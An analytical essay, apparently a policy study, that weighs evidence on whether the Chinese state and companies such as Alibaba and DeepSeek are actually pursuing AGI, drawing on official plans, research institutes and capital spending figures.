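Reading "frontier" as a reference to AGI is the weakest step, because almost no evidence could count against it. A leader who wanted better chips and robots and had never considered AGI could have made the same speeches. Johnson's reading of an industry ministry instruction has a similar problem. In June 2025 the ministry told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", and Johnson concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But "general" here means the opposite of "industry-specific" and describes a model with many uses, like the chatbots already on sale.

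AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reaches the opposite conclusion about the April 2025 Politburo session. It quotes the state broadcaster's headline calling for "an application-oriented approach".

Johnson could reply that Party leaders speak in generalities and leave the details to officials, whose actions are therefore a better guide. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the staged debate of early 2025, applied this test to the Politburo's 2023 call to develop 通用人工智能. The industry ministry responded with a funding round that grouped AGI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, about 1% of the size of the largest American clusters. Beijing's city government did rather more, with 2023 measures that included pooling compute from several clouds, paying for research on algorithms and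 exploring new paths to AGI. Johnson's reply therefore gets some support from the city government's actions but very little from the ministry's.

### More than one route

CSET's work on the subject relies more on what Chinese institutes are researching than on leaders' speeches. William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China, leads it with Huey-Meei Chang. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), Hannas, Chang and colleagues argue that American companies have bet nearly everything on language models, while China also funds other ways of reaching AGI and would have something to fall back on if progress on language models stalled.

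One approach to general AI is to imitate the brain more closely. Developers improve ordinary neural networks largely by adding more of the same simple units, whereas a brain has many types of neuron with selective connections between them. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a general AI from spiking neural networks, in which units send pulses whose timing matters. Other Chinese researchers want to connect brains directly to computers. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, an earlier paper by Hannas and Chang, describes a state-backed plan to gain a "first-mover advantage" by modelling human cognition.

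Embodied AI, the other main alternative, learns by acting, whether in a robot, a car or a simulated body. A language model learns what "heavy" means from other words, while a robot can learn it by lifting a box too quickly and dropping it. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mobile robots on an assembly line that build a sports car, then an SUV, then a light truck. Each robot collects data on everything it touches and shares it with the others. As the robots improve, they can take on more kinds of work, which gives them more to learn from.

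In its reply to Schmidt and Shanahan, CSET argued that putting AI into factories and homes is one of the routes to AGI, so a Chinese official need not choose between adoption and AGI. This is a stronger argument than saying that a large country can do two things at once, because it gives officials who want AGI a reason to push adoption.

It doesn't show that they have that reason. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for some 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion), which a city might want simply because robots sell. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, points to a growing labour shortage and rising wages, and lists AGI only as "possibly" among the benefits policymakers see. An article in American Affairs describes embodied AGI as a real school of thought in China, but one with less influence on policy than the view of AI as a general-purpose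 technology. Hannas and colleagues admit that embodiment will not lead automatically to AGI and that much of the research may just produce better robots. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), nobody in China or the West had yet built the autonomous, constantly updated systems that some researchers imagine as the basis for embodied AGI.

The best reply is a guide that China's national standards library issued in October 2024. It grades embodied intelligence in five stages, the fifth of which is AGI, so its scope clearly extends beyond better factory robots. Still, the top of a scale isn't necessarily a target. Regulators around the world use a scale for self-driving cars that ends with a car able to drive anywhere, though few have committed to building one.

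CSET's evidence about researchers is also less decisive than it looks. For the January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues found 78 Chinese papers on AGI and language models, discarded 15 as off topic, and chose 24 of the remaining 63 to show Chinese scientists tackling the models' shortcomings. Several of the 24 aim to improve language models rather than replace them. Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie, whose companies now build language models, co-wrote one of the 24, on controlling what such models write. The report's technical doubts are also out of date. It describes language models as lacking any explicit mechanism for reasoning, but a few months later such models won gold medals in mathematics.

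Sources disagree on what the researchers mean by 通用人工智能. Hannas and Chang told Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably. But CSET's own translators chose "general purpose AI" for the English version of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), explaining that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition. That translation fits the article poorly. Its subject, Song-Chun Zhu, requires a general AI to handle unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing and act on its own values, which is much closer to AGI than to a chatbot.

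### Wuhan

Zhu is central to CSET's most detailed example, a pair of projects in a high-tech zone in Wuhan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" there in May 2021. The platform was meant to bring AI into the city's industry, business and science. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, handles text, images and other media and reportedly has 100 billion parameters. CSET found that the computing centre that hosts it was serving about 300 companies by September 2024.

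Peking University opened an institute in the same zone in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". The simulator is a three-dimensional virtual society of millions of simulated people and draws on data about real individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies before adopting them. Zhu has said it could also give early warnings and monitor population movement. Version 1.0 was running by October 2024, and the national science foundation included work of this kind in its 2025 funding guide for AGI research.

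CSET describes the intended route to AGI as a loop. The developers give the AI a set of values, including the Party's, which are supposed to drive its exploration and keep what it learns acceptable to the Party. The AI advises the city's companies and officials and learns from the results. As it improves, it becomes useful in more of the city, which gives it more to learn from.

If the simulator predicted that closing a bridge would push commuters onto the metro, the next day's passenger numbers would show whether it was right, and the developers could correct the model. After a few hundred such corrections, Wuhan would have an excellent model of its traffic. It is much less clear why the system would also get better at chemistry or contract law. The simulator is an ambitious tool for governing a city, but its path to AGI is still a theory, and CSET reports no test of whether skills learned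 this way carry over to other fields.

The computing centre is also small by the standards of frontier laboratories. In September 2024 its capacity was 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. By Luong's training figures, the centre would need about 14 months at full speed, with no other customers, to match the computation used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and about 40 years to match Grok 4. Wuhan as a whole expected to have 75 times as much capacity in 2025, but spread among several centres that are also used for other work.

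Zhu would say this is the wrong measure. He accuses Americans of presenting data, compute and chips as barriers that no other country can overcome, and wants China to pursue "small data, big tasks" instead. His other institute, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), has built an agent called Tong Tong to show how this approach might work. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he describes the agent as a baby that started with toys on a table. Its developers then added a room, an apartment with a washing machine, a younger brother and a kindergarten. It now operates in a simulated town, where it has had to question residents to find out who was responsible for a cat.

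Children do learn in roughly this order, and from far less data than a language model. But an agent can be placed in the same settings as a child without acquiring a child's abilities, and Zhu's account includes no scores or comparisons. ChinaTalk's sceptic observes that the field of AI is "littered with the bones of research agendas" that would have produced AGI if they had worked. BIGAI is hard to count as a serious contender until its methods do something that language models can't.

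State support for BIGAI can be evidence of what the state wants. The science and education ministries and the city of Beijing backed the institute, and they could sincerely want AGI even if they were wrong about the technology. But the amount they are willing to spend also matters. Governments have funded nuclear fusion research for decades without making fusion central to their energy policy. BIGAI and the Wuhan projects show that parts of the Chinese state are paying for research aimed at AGI, which is more than many sceptics allow but less than Johnson's "top-priority project".

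### Local projects and national aims

CSET expects the Wuhan system to spread if it succeeds, because Beijing often tries out a technology in one place before adopting it nationally. At least two earlier cases started in Wuhan. But it is difficult to say how strongly two successes support this prediction without knowing how many local trials never led to national adoption.

Local governments also have their own reasons for announcing AGI projects. In Anhui, winners of a general AI competition could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects locally, which suggests the province was trying to attract companies. Inner Mongolia held its competition in Ulanqab, a city that earns money from data centres. According to ChinaTalk's sceptic, the details in such plans are mostly about health care, government services and self-driving cars.

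Projects that central bodies joined are better evidence of a national effort. These include BIGAI and robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai, both of which began in 2023 and gained national status a year later. In March 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), the draft of the national five-year plan included a clause about exploring ways to develop AGI. But a single clause suggests that AGI was not a top priority, and the draft came five months after Johnson had described AGI as already an explicit policy goal.

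### Whether the companies fit

ChinaTalk's believer cites several signs that the state and the companies had become close. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi. When the Bank of China announced its trillion yuan for AI, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, co-chaired the event, and the bank's chairman called AI "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers.

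Gao's article is the strongest evidence here, because the Party's own newspaper published it and "strong AI" usually means something like human-level intelligence. But it is a scientist's advice, not a decision by the leadership. The meetings are weaker evidence. The sceptic notes that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD, and that Liang's talk with Li seems to have produced only a mention of AI Plus, large models and AI-enabled phones. Li Keqiang, then premier, also courted Jack Ma in 2013, but the government later cracked down on Alibaba anyway.

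People who think the state and the companies pursue AGI together also point out that prominent Chinese figures worry about AGI as a threat to humanity's existence. This suggests that these figures think AGI is possible, but it isn't evidence of an intent to build it. People who fear AGI may be the least likely to want the state to build it.

Johnson's use of Wu's speech rests on a larger inference. Wu was speaking for Alibaba, a listed company with cloud services to sell, and Johnson offers no evidence that officials requested or approved the speech. Geopolitechs cautions that a Chinese company's public remarks about AGI often reflect one person's view, because many companies have no agreed definition of the term. This caution hardly applies to Wu, who has repeated the goal to investors, but it does apply to some researchers whom Western writers quote.

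In Johnson's defence, Alibaba's leaders had reason to be careful after what happened to Ma, and Wu would have been reckless to announce a goal that the Party opposed. The speech is therefore reasonable evidence that the Party tolerates talk of superintelligence, but much weaker evidence of what the Party wants. Wu was more restrained about superintelligence at the government's own conference in Wuzhen. If he had thought officials most wanted to hear about AGI, he would probably have been bolder there than in the speech.

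The companies and the institutes share some ideas. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes Zhang Peng on giving an AI brain "hands and feet" so that it can act on the world, receive feedback and revise itself. CSET's embodied AI report quotes a similar idea from Wu's speech, in which he expects AI to surpass people by learning from the physical world. But Liang's plan leaves robots until last, which is almost the opposite of Zhu's programme.

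Zhu doesn't sound like a partner in a joint project either. He says that most people at the companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term to raise money and attract attention. He may just be irritated by better-funded rivals, but he runs the institute whose purpose is most clearly AGI, and he thinks the companies are heading in the wrong direction.

Johnson and CSET could leave out the companies and keep most of their case. Without Wu's speech, they would still have BIGAI, the Wuhan simulator, the brain research and the provincial plans. These are evidence about the state, and they would count against the state claim even if no Chinese founder had ever mentioned AGI. For the same reason, they do little to show that the state and the companies are acting together. Showing that would take something like a state contract with an AGI target, or an official directing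 a company's research towards AGI.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) takes a position between Johnson's and the sceptics'. It describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing, but not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and says it may never become one.

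## Whether official documents make AGI a goal

Chinese government plans often set numerical targets with deadlines. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for forest on 25.8% of the country's land, about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 base stations for an upgraded version of 5G. A target for AGI would be harder to write because nobody agrees on how to measure it, but officials could still attach a budget, a date or an amount of compute. A document should therefore count as making AGI a goal only if it uses the term 通用人工智能 to mean something close to human-level AI and attaches money or a deadline to it.

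### A research topic in 2017

The 2017 AI plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, uses the term "general artificial intelligence". Johnson cites its research topic "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", although he also writes that early policy stopped short of using the term.

The phrase is about mathematical theory and doesn't specify how capable the resulting AI should be. The plan's 2030 deadline, as ChinaTalk describes it, was for making China the world's main centre of AI innovation. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heide writes that the plan and the documents that followed it rarely mentioned general systems, even as Chinese interest in companies such as OpenAI grew.

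### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

In April 2023, the Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, discussed 通用人工智能 at one of its regular meetings on the economy. In one sentence of the official summary, it called on officials to attach importance to the technology's development (要重视通用人工智能发展), create a good environment for innovation and pay attention to preventing risks. According to Heide, no previous Politburo summary had promoted the technology.

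通用 means "for general use". The Five-Year Plan, for instance, calls for both a 通用 quantum computer, which could run many kinds of program, and a 专用, or special-purpose, one. In this sense, 通用人工智能 is AI that can do many different tasks, unlike a system that only recognises faces. But people also use 通用人工智能 to translate the English "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that resembles or equals human intelligence. The Chinese scholar Yan Hongxiu distinguishes the same two meanings. Another scholar, Liu Yongmou, points out that the field has no agreed definition of the term and urges policymakers to weigh the competing uses carefully.

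If the Politburo intended the first meaning, it was telling officials that China needed versatile models like ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. The risks would then be those of a chatbot, such as false information or politically unwelcome answers. If it intended the second, it wanted China to work towards AI as capable as a person, which nobody had built, and the risks could include losing control of it.

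People at the time read the sentence in different ways. The South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI" and explained it as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". On the day of the meeting, a Chinese brokerage's note to investors defined the term as machines that think like people and do many kinds of work. Despite this stronger definition, the brokerage recommended watching seven industries that included smart cars, smart home appliances and smart care for the elderly.

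The Economic Daily, a government-run newspaper, quoted the Politburo and defined 通用人工智能 as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" (Heide's translation). This describes something more advanced than the chatbots of 2023, which had little autonomy and did not learn from experience, but the definition includes no comparison with people.

The Party often explains a major announcement later in its own media. By ChinaTalk's account, a People's Daily article did this a couple of months after the meeting. It contrasted specialised AI with AI that can handle multiple tasks, and described the second kind as still at an early stage. This is the best evidence for the weaker meaning, although it was an opinion article and "early stage" would also have described human-level AI. The timing also favours the weaker meaning, since ChatGPT had put the subject on the leaders'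 agenda. The drafters quite possibly never chose between the meanings, because an official who had just seen ChatGPT for the first time had little reason to ask whether it was a finished product or the first step towards something greater.

Whichever meaning they intended, the sentence contained no sum of money and no date.

### What cities and ministries did with it

Beijing's city government published two documents within weeks of each other, both with 通用人工智能 in the title. Many of the country's leading AI companies are in the city, and officials called the need for compute "urgent". Heide reports that officials planned a partnership between Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre to subsidise compute for teams building large models. The city would also use capacity in nearby Tianjin and Hebei. A second partnership, with nine founding members, would supply training data.

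These measures fit the weaker meaning, because companies in Beijing were already training general-purpose models and needed chips and data to do it. Other parts of the documents fit AGI better. The city wanted basic research on how AI could reason and act as an agent, and on alternatives to the usual methods of building general AI, as well as research on getting models to follow human intentions. The same set of measures therefore used the term both for models that companies were already training in 2023 and for a long-term research aim. The measures supported a city plan for 2023 to 2025, which aimed to make Beijing a global centre for AI, so 2025 was not a deadline for AGI.

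In other places, the term covered even more. Anhui's three-year plan also ran to 2025, and more than 300 teams entered the related competition. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute opened an AGI centre in 2024 to study large models and develop software for parallel computing. In April 2025, Shanghai announced five branches of AGI: embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence. These could include a warehouse robot, a model that predicts protein shapes and a fleet of drones. An official who can fund nearly any advanced AI as AGI may use the term without wanting human-level AI.

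The industry ministry's funding call, which included data centres, is unusual because it combined the term AGI with an amount of hardware and a date. ChinaTalk reports that the centres were due by 2025, so the deadline was for construction, not for reaching a level of intelligence. The centres' small size also suggests that the ministry did not think the Politburo had ordered human-level AI.

### Applications first

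The Politburo's economic meeting in April 2025 also dealt with AI. This time, according to Xinhua, the instruction was to speed up AI Plus.

Xi Jinping chaired a separate Politburo study session on AI the same day, the first on the subject since 2018. Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), calls for a focus on applications and does not mention AGI, a budget or a deadline. DeepSeek had released R1 three months earlier, which gave China's leaders more reason to talk about AGI than in 2023, but neither of that day's instructions on AI concerned AGI.

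Xi spoke of winning superiority in AI, which Johnson treats as tacit support for AGI. But in Xinhua's summary, Xi said this would require breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and a concentrated effort on core technologies such as high-end chips and basic software. A government worried only about American export controls would also want those technologies. Xi also said that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

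In August 2025, the State Council issued its AI Plus opinions ("opinions" here are instructions to lower levels of government), with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The passages Johnson quotes promise a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", a new, AI-led way of doing science, and agents throughout the economy and public administration. None of these passages contains the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), and Johnson calls the capabilities they describe "AGI-adjacent".

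The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (July 2026), gives an idea of what officials measure when they put such a programme into practice. Its two main numerical targets for 2030 are for the core industries of the "intelligent economy" to be worth more than 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion) and for more than 90% of potential users to have adopted AI agents, AI devices and similar applications.

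Chongqing's adoption target measures how widely AI is used, not how capable it is. The city would meet the target if every clinic and factory were using a mediocre agent by 2030. A system that could do any job would add almost nothing to the adoption figures if the laboratory that built it were its only user.

Matt Sheehan points out that Americans fit every development in AI into a story about AGI, and this habit explains much of the disagreement about AI Plus. Someone who already expects AGI can see millions of agents as a step towards it, while officials working to an adoption target only need to know how many people use them. Sheehan's view is also consistent with how enthusiastic the opinions are about AI, because a government can expect AI to transform the economy without expecting any single system to match a person.

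### The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan

General AI returned to national policy in March 2026 with the new Five-Year Plan, which includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore paths for the development of general AI"). The phrase appears in a section on models and algorithms, after a clause that encourages work on agents, embodied AI and other technologies. The plan gives no budget or date for this exploration.

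In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology, translates the term in the clause as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions of AGI, which usually emphasise human-like intelligence.

The plan's next sentence gives a reason to doubt that translation, because it directs officials to promote 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and industry-specific models. The drafters therefore had another term for the versatile models that companies already sell, and they wanted officials to promote those models rather than look for a path to them. In this document, 通用人工智能 probably means something that does not exist yet. Costigan reaches nearly the same conclusion, reading the word "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term goal.

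"Explore" is weaker than the language the plan uses for other technologies. The plan calls for developing a fault-tolerant, general-purpose quantum computer, which would also be a new kind of machine. It calls for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Its list of future industries includes nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and 6G, but not AGI. None of the plan's 20 main indicators measures AI directly. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5% to 12.5%.

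A box on frontier research contains stronger evidence that Beijing wants AGI. Its entry on brain science ends with an instruction to build 类脑通用智能系统, a "brain-like general intelligence system". "Build" is much stronger than "explore", and the comparison with the brain makes it more likely that "general intelligence" means human-like intelligence. But the entry is mostly about understanding the brain and treating its diseases, and it does not specify how capable the system should be, so a laboratory could follow the instruction by building one far less capable than a person. The box's separate entry on AI lists better chips, new model architectures, explainable algorithms and safety research as goals, but not AGI.

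The plan gives much more attention to AI as a whole. In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. The plan includes a programme of work for AI Plus, covering science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. It also calls for a feasibility study of very large computing clusters. Building them would remove one of the sceptics' main pieces of evidence, but the plan doesn't commit to that, and the clusters would also be useful for AI Plus.

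The government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI, according to Costigan, who thinks AGI deserved a place in a five-year plan but was not urgent enough for a one-year plan. That seems right, and it suggests that the leadership has a longer timetable than the American executives who, Costigan notes, expected AGI or something like it within a year or two.

### What officials have said aloud

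Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the sceptic cites this as evidence that China is not racing, and the believer dismisses it as diplomacy meant to reassure Americans. The remark is weak evidence for either side, because a government that was racing would have even more reason to make it.

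Gao Wen's People's Daily article on strong AI is evidence to the contrary. Gao runs Pengcheng Laboratory, a research partner of Huawei. The newspaper published the article, *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, in a series on studying Xi's ideas, which gave it more authority than an ordinary opinion piece. According to the Chinese text on Laoyaoba, a technology site, Gao wrote that whoever takes the initiative in AI will have more say internationally.

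This language is competitive, but Gao was promising China more influence, much less than the permanent dominance that some Americans expect from AGI. Gao also wrote that AI has the typical features of a general-purpose technology and emphasised its use in manufacturing. Although the article is about strong AI, much of its argument is the one that officials make for AI Plus.

Xi visited the White House on 24 September 2026, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. According to the White House, Xi and Donald Trump also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

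The White House's account of a shared term provides very little evidence of what China is trying to build. Taken literally, it would mean that Xi had adopted a more ambitious term than any in the Five-Year Plan's chapters on AI, but "super intelligence" was a replacement for "AI", so it covers existing systems, such as a program that schedules hospital appointments. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) describes "SI" as the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI. The English term is now ambiguous, much like 通用人工智能.

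China's account had a different emphasis. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), whose title quotes the Chinese side, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse and abuse. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted limits on the technology.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they took positions similar to their earlier ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) both report that Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi asked for cooperation on safety. Xi again said that AI should stay under human control.

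AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed on a human role in military decisions that use AI. Faisal quotes him as saying that "SI" should not be "autonomous for major military actions". That rule would apply to a fairly simple targeting system as much as to a superintelligence.

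Xi's phrase is poor evidence that AGI is a goal, because a government could insist on human control whether it was building AGI or hoped AGI would never arrive. The phrase is slightly better evidence of concern. A leader who thought of AI only as software for factories would have less reason to raise human control with an American president twice in two months, although worries about autonomous weapons might be enough to explain it.

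### The state claim, level by level

The state claim has been true of the national leadership throughout. It was weakest in 2023, when the Politburo singled out 通用人工智能 (general AI) and may have meant human-level AI. By 2025 the leaders' instructions were about applications, chips and software. General AI returned in 2026 as a subject for exploration, this time probably meaning human-level AI. The leadership has therefore not ignored or rejected AGI. But the state claim is about priorities, and the leaders have set no target for AGI, as they have for 5G base stations. The published plans also give it no budget of its own.

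Some central government ministries are paying for research that aims at AGI, but their documents don't amount to a national programme. The science and education ministries have backed Song-Chun Zhu's AGI institute since 2020, and the industry ministry has offered money for small projects under the name of AGI.

Beijing's city government is the clearest exception. Its 2023 measures used the term AGI and included subsidised compute and research that went beyond existing models, so AGI was one of the city's policy goals from then until at least 2025. The case is less certain for Anhui and Shanghai, where the label covered many other kinds of AI.

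Published documents can't rule out a secret programme, and the leadership may have changed its mind since March 2026. The next annual work report, due in March 2027, will be one of the first places a change could appear. Another mention of exploring AGI would add little, but a budget or a target date would be the first strong evidence that the state has made AGI a goal.

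## Whether the companies' conduct matches their words

When the leaders of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu talk about AGI, it could be marketing, since they would have reasons to do so even if they did not believe in it. Investors will pay more for a share in what might become the world's largest industry. Good researchers can choose their employer, and many would rather work on AGI than on a chatbot for banks. Customers may assume that a company aiming for AGI has better models.

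Afra Wang describes a "faith gap" in which people use the word AGI constantly without believing in it. This is the best version of the doubt because it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. In Beijing, Wang had a "DeepDrink" at AGI Bar. In Shanghai, Wang concluded that exhibitors were using "AI" as a gimmick to satisfy official directives and qualify for funding. A founder could call AGI the company's mission the way other founders promise to put customers first, without meaning to deceive anyone and without changing what the staff work on.

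Wang thought in September 2025 that the gap might be closing, partly because of Wu's speech. But a speech is weak evidence, since the question is whether people who make such speeches mean them.

### How investors responded

Alibaba's Hong Kong shares had risen 6.3% to HK$169.40 by late morning on the day of Wu's superintelligence speech (Zhang, 2025, *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point*). With about 18.6 billion shares outstanding, the rise added roughly HK$186 billion (US$24 billion) to the company's value, more than Alibaba planned to spend on AI infrastructure in a year. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to the talk of superintelligence, because Wu also promised that morning to spend more than he had already committed. Even so, the reaction would have given a chief executive a reason to make such a speech again.

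Alibaba's shares did much worse in 2026, falling about 43% between the start of the year and 20 November, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That day, two months after the "machine intelligence" speech, they traded at around HK$82, less than half their price on the morning of the 2025 speech. The fall doesn't show how investors judged the second speech, because other events could also have affected the price. Alibaba had sold about HK$80 billion of new shares in August, the US government had announced new chip rules on 16 November, and Hong Kong technology shares were at their lowest of the year. But if Wu's forecasts were meant only to support the share price, they were no longer doing so.

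### A test of conduct

The best evidence that a company believes in its stated aim is an action that was expensive and would have been odd without that belief. A data centre is expensive, but a company that only wants to rent out servers would build one too. Yang named Moonshot after its mission to reach AGI, which would be a little odd if he did not believe in it, but choosing a name costs nothing.

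A company's conduct is better evidence that it is pursuing AGI when that conduct is hard to explain otherwise. Similarly, owning expensive running shoes is weak evidence that someone is training for a marathon, since many people wear them for other reasons. Running 20 kilometres before work every week through January is stronger evidence, because few other goals would explain it.

### Alibaba's data centres

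Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years averages about 127 billion yuan a year, or $17.7 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Alibaba began spending at roughly that pace. In its results for the September quarter of 2025, finance chief Toby Xu said the company had put about 120 billion yuan into AI and cloud infrastructure over the previous four quarters.

Spending then rose sharply. Alibaba (2026) reported capital expenditure of 67.7 billion yuan for the June quarter of 2026, and 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) gives 50.5 billion for the September quarter. The two quarters total $17.5 billion, almost what the original plan implied for a full year. These figures cover the whole company, though most of the money went into cloud infrastructure. They overstate the growth in computing power, because chip components had become more expensive.

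Alibaba's capital spending in the June quarter was almost three times the cash that its operations brought in. But the company has a commercial reason to spend this much. According to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, Wu expects investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years, and wants Alibaba's cloud business to earn more than $100 billion a year from outside customers by 2030, with a 20% profit margin. A chief executive who believed those figures would build the same data centres even if they thought superintelligence was nonsense.

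The target of building data centres that can draw more than 20 gigawatts of electricity by 2032 is weaker evidence still, because a promise for 2032 is easy to make in 2026. Wu announced the target in September 2026. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reports that he said on the November earnings call that Alibaba might lower it and spend somewhat less. He attributed this to changes around the world in government policy on computing. He also promised to invest more aggressively in Chinese chips and their supply chain.

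How Alibaba allocates its chips is more revealing than how many it buys. Under the plan Wu described in November, the flagship chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, would go first to Alibaba's own models and a few close partners, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Wu also said that demand for computing exceeded supply, so Alibaba gives up short-term rental income on every chip it uses for training. But Wu justified this by saying that stronger models would keep customers, so it is only modest evidence of a belief in superintelligence.

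### Beside the American companies

The four largest American technology investors planned $828 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). At the pace of its last two reported quarters, Alibaba would spend about $35 billion in a year.

| Company | Planned for 2026 | Multiple of Alibaba's original plan ($17.7 billion a year) | Multiple of Alibaba's recent pace ($35 billion a year) |
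|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | 12 | 6 |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | 12 | 6 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | 10 | 5 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | 8 | 4 |
| All four | up to $740 billion | 42 | 21 |

The figure of 42 is slightly unfair because it compares four companies with one and uses an Alibaba spending plan that is now too low. A better summary is that a single American company spends four to six times as much as Alibaba. None of these figures covers only AI, and Amazon's, for instance, also includes warehouses.

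The spending gap is good evidence of what the companies can afford. Alibaba's entire revenue in the year to March 2026 was $148 billion, so it could not have matched the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft even if it had spent all of it. Alibaba's capital spending was still considerable for its size, at 22% of revenue in the June and September quarters.

The gap is much poorer evidence about intent, because a company's spending depends on what it can buy as well as what it wants. If a government rations petrol to ten litres a week, someone who longs to drive across the continent and someone who only drives to the shops may buy the same amount, so you couldn't tell from their purchases where they wanted to go.

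Chinese AI companies are in a similar position with chips. American rules already barred them from buying the most advanced ones directly, and the rules announced on 16 November would make it harder to rent such chips in other countries, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Faces Proposed U.S. Chip Curbs as Cloud Growth Comes Into Focus* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions meant that the company's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026). Liang had also told investors that chips were hard to find at a reasonable price.

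Alibaba's revenue limits its spending on data centres, as does its access to chips. Comparing that spending with Microsoft's would be far more informative if Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they could afford. If Alibaba then spent 5% of its revenue on data centres while Microsoft spent several times that share, it would be reasonable to conclude that Alibaba wanted AGI less, or expected it later.

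### DeepSeek's early chips

DeepSeek's conduct matches its words best, mainly because of what Liang did before he attracted much attention. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was buying chips in bulk before ChatGPT appeared, when talking about AGI would have impressed few investors. A quantitative fund can use such chips to look for patterns in share prices, so the purchases alone don't show that he was pursuing AGI. Setting up a separate laboratory in 2023 and paying for all its early research is harder to explain as part of trading. The cost fell largely on Liang's own business, and he did not claim a commercial reason for it.

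Liang has also turned down ways to make money. Alibaba advertises models for video, images, audio and music in its June-quarter results, but Liang sees no use in video generation for now, and in 2024 he preferred to leave applications to others. This fits his stated aim well, but it is less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because any small company has to choose what to work on, and many business advisers would have told DeepSeek to do one thing well.

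DeepSeek's low prices are weaker evidence that it has no interest in profit, because Liang says in the leaked transcript that those prices bring in a good profit. Customers pay $0.87 for a million tokens of output from its V4 model, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

### Why train a model at all?

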